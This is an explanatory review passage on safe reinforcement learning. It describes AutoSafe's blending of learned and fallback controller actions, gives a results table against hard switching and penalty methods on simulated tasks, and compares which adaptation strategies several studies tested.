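A hard switch to a fallback can interfere with relearning. While the fallback is in control, the agent's own choice has no effect, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next takeover. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a weighted average of the two controllers' actions. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

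action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The margin m is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary. The agent learns a number p that sets how late the safe controller steps in. Halfway to the boundary, at m = 0.5, the safe action has a weight of 38% if p is 1 but only 0.7% if p is 10. At the boundary, the safe controller has full control for any p. The blend also reduces random exploration near the boundary, because the learned action's smaller weight shrinks its random variation.

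Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with seven other methods on four simulated tasks. The table shows the average return over five training runs for four of the methods, with the number of safety violations in brackets.

| Task | No protection | Penalty on violations | Hard switch (Simplex) | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 479 (74) | 475 (99) | 385 (0) | 478 (0) |
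| Controlling blood glucose | −155 (24) | −193 (24) | −124 (0) | −131 (0) |
| Flying a drone to a goal | 0.6 (2,437) | 0 (262,756) | 18 (50) | 741 (0) |
| Walking on uneven ground | 602 (1,896) | 18 (17,825) | 1,881 (0.2) | 2,015 (0) |

AutoSafe's clearest advantage was on the drone task. The hard switch did slightly better on glucose, and the difference on the walking task was small compared with the variation between runs. The results also depend on when the safe controller takes full control. With the setting that delayed takeover longest, AutoSafe averaged one violation on the drone task and one on the walking task. With a more cautious setting than the one in the table, neither method had violations on the walking task, and the hard switch earned 1,970 to AutoSafe's 1,479.

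AutoSafe also learned safely on a real cart and pole in three runs, and the safe controller's influence declined as the policy improved. Cao and colleagues tested moving obstacles in simulation, but they didn't change the dynamics after deployment. They calculate the safe controller and its boundary from a model of the machine. If ice makes that model wrong, AutoSafe may hand control to a safe controller that no longer works.

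Blending also requires actions that are sensible to average. The delivery robot can average two braking forces, but if one controller steers left around a lamp post and the other steers right, the average can steer the robot straight into it.

### Which responses researchers have compared

These experiments measure different things, so their percentages can't be used to rank the systems against each other. Each study compares only some of the possible responses:

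| Study | Compared on the same task | Not compared |
|---|---|---|
| Hamadanian and colleagues | An unchanged policy, relearning with and without a fallback, and several ways to avoid forgetting | Training for the worst case |
| Soni and colleagues | An unchanged policy, a conventional estimator and two ways to adjust actions | Relearning on live calls |
| Danesh and colleagues | UARL and other algorithms that learn from recordings or transfer between environments | A fallback that takes over during deployment |
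| Cao and colleagues | Blending, hard switching, action filters and penalties | Any of these after a change in dynamics |

Hamadanian and colleagues gave every method the same kind of safeguard in their tests on the recorded web traffic. The comparison therefore shows which way of relearning worked best with a fallback available, but not whether relearning was better than staying with the fallback.

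These studies also leave the choice between adjusting and relearning largely untested. When Vernade and colleagues halved the damping in a running robot's joints, an adaptive controller restored much of the frozen policy's performance. They mention continuing to train the policy as an alternative but didn't try it, so we can't tell from their experiment which approach would have recovered sooner or with fewer falls.
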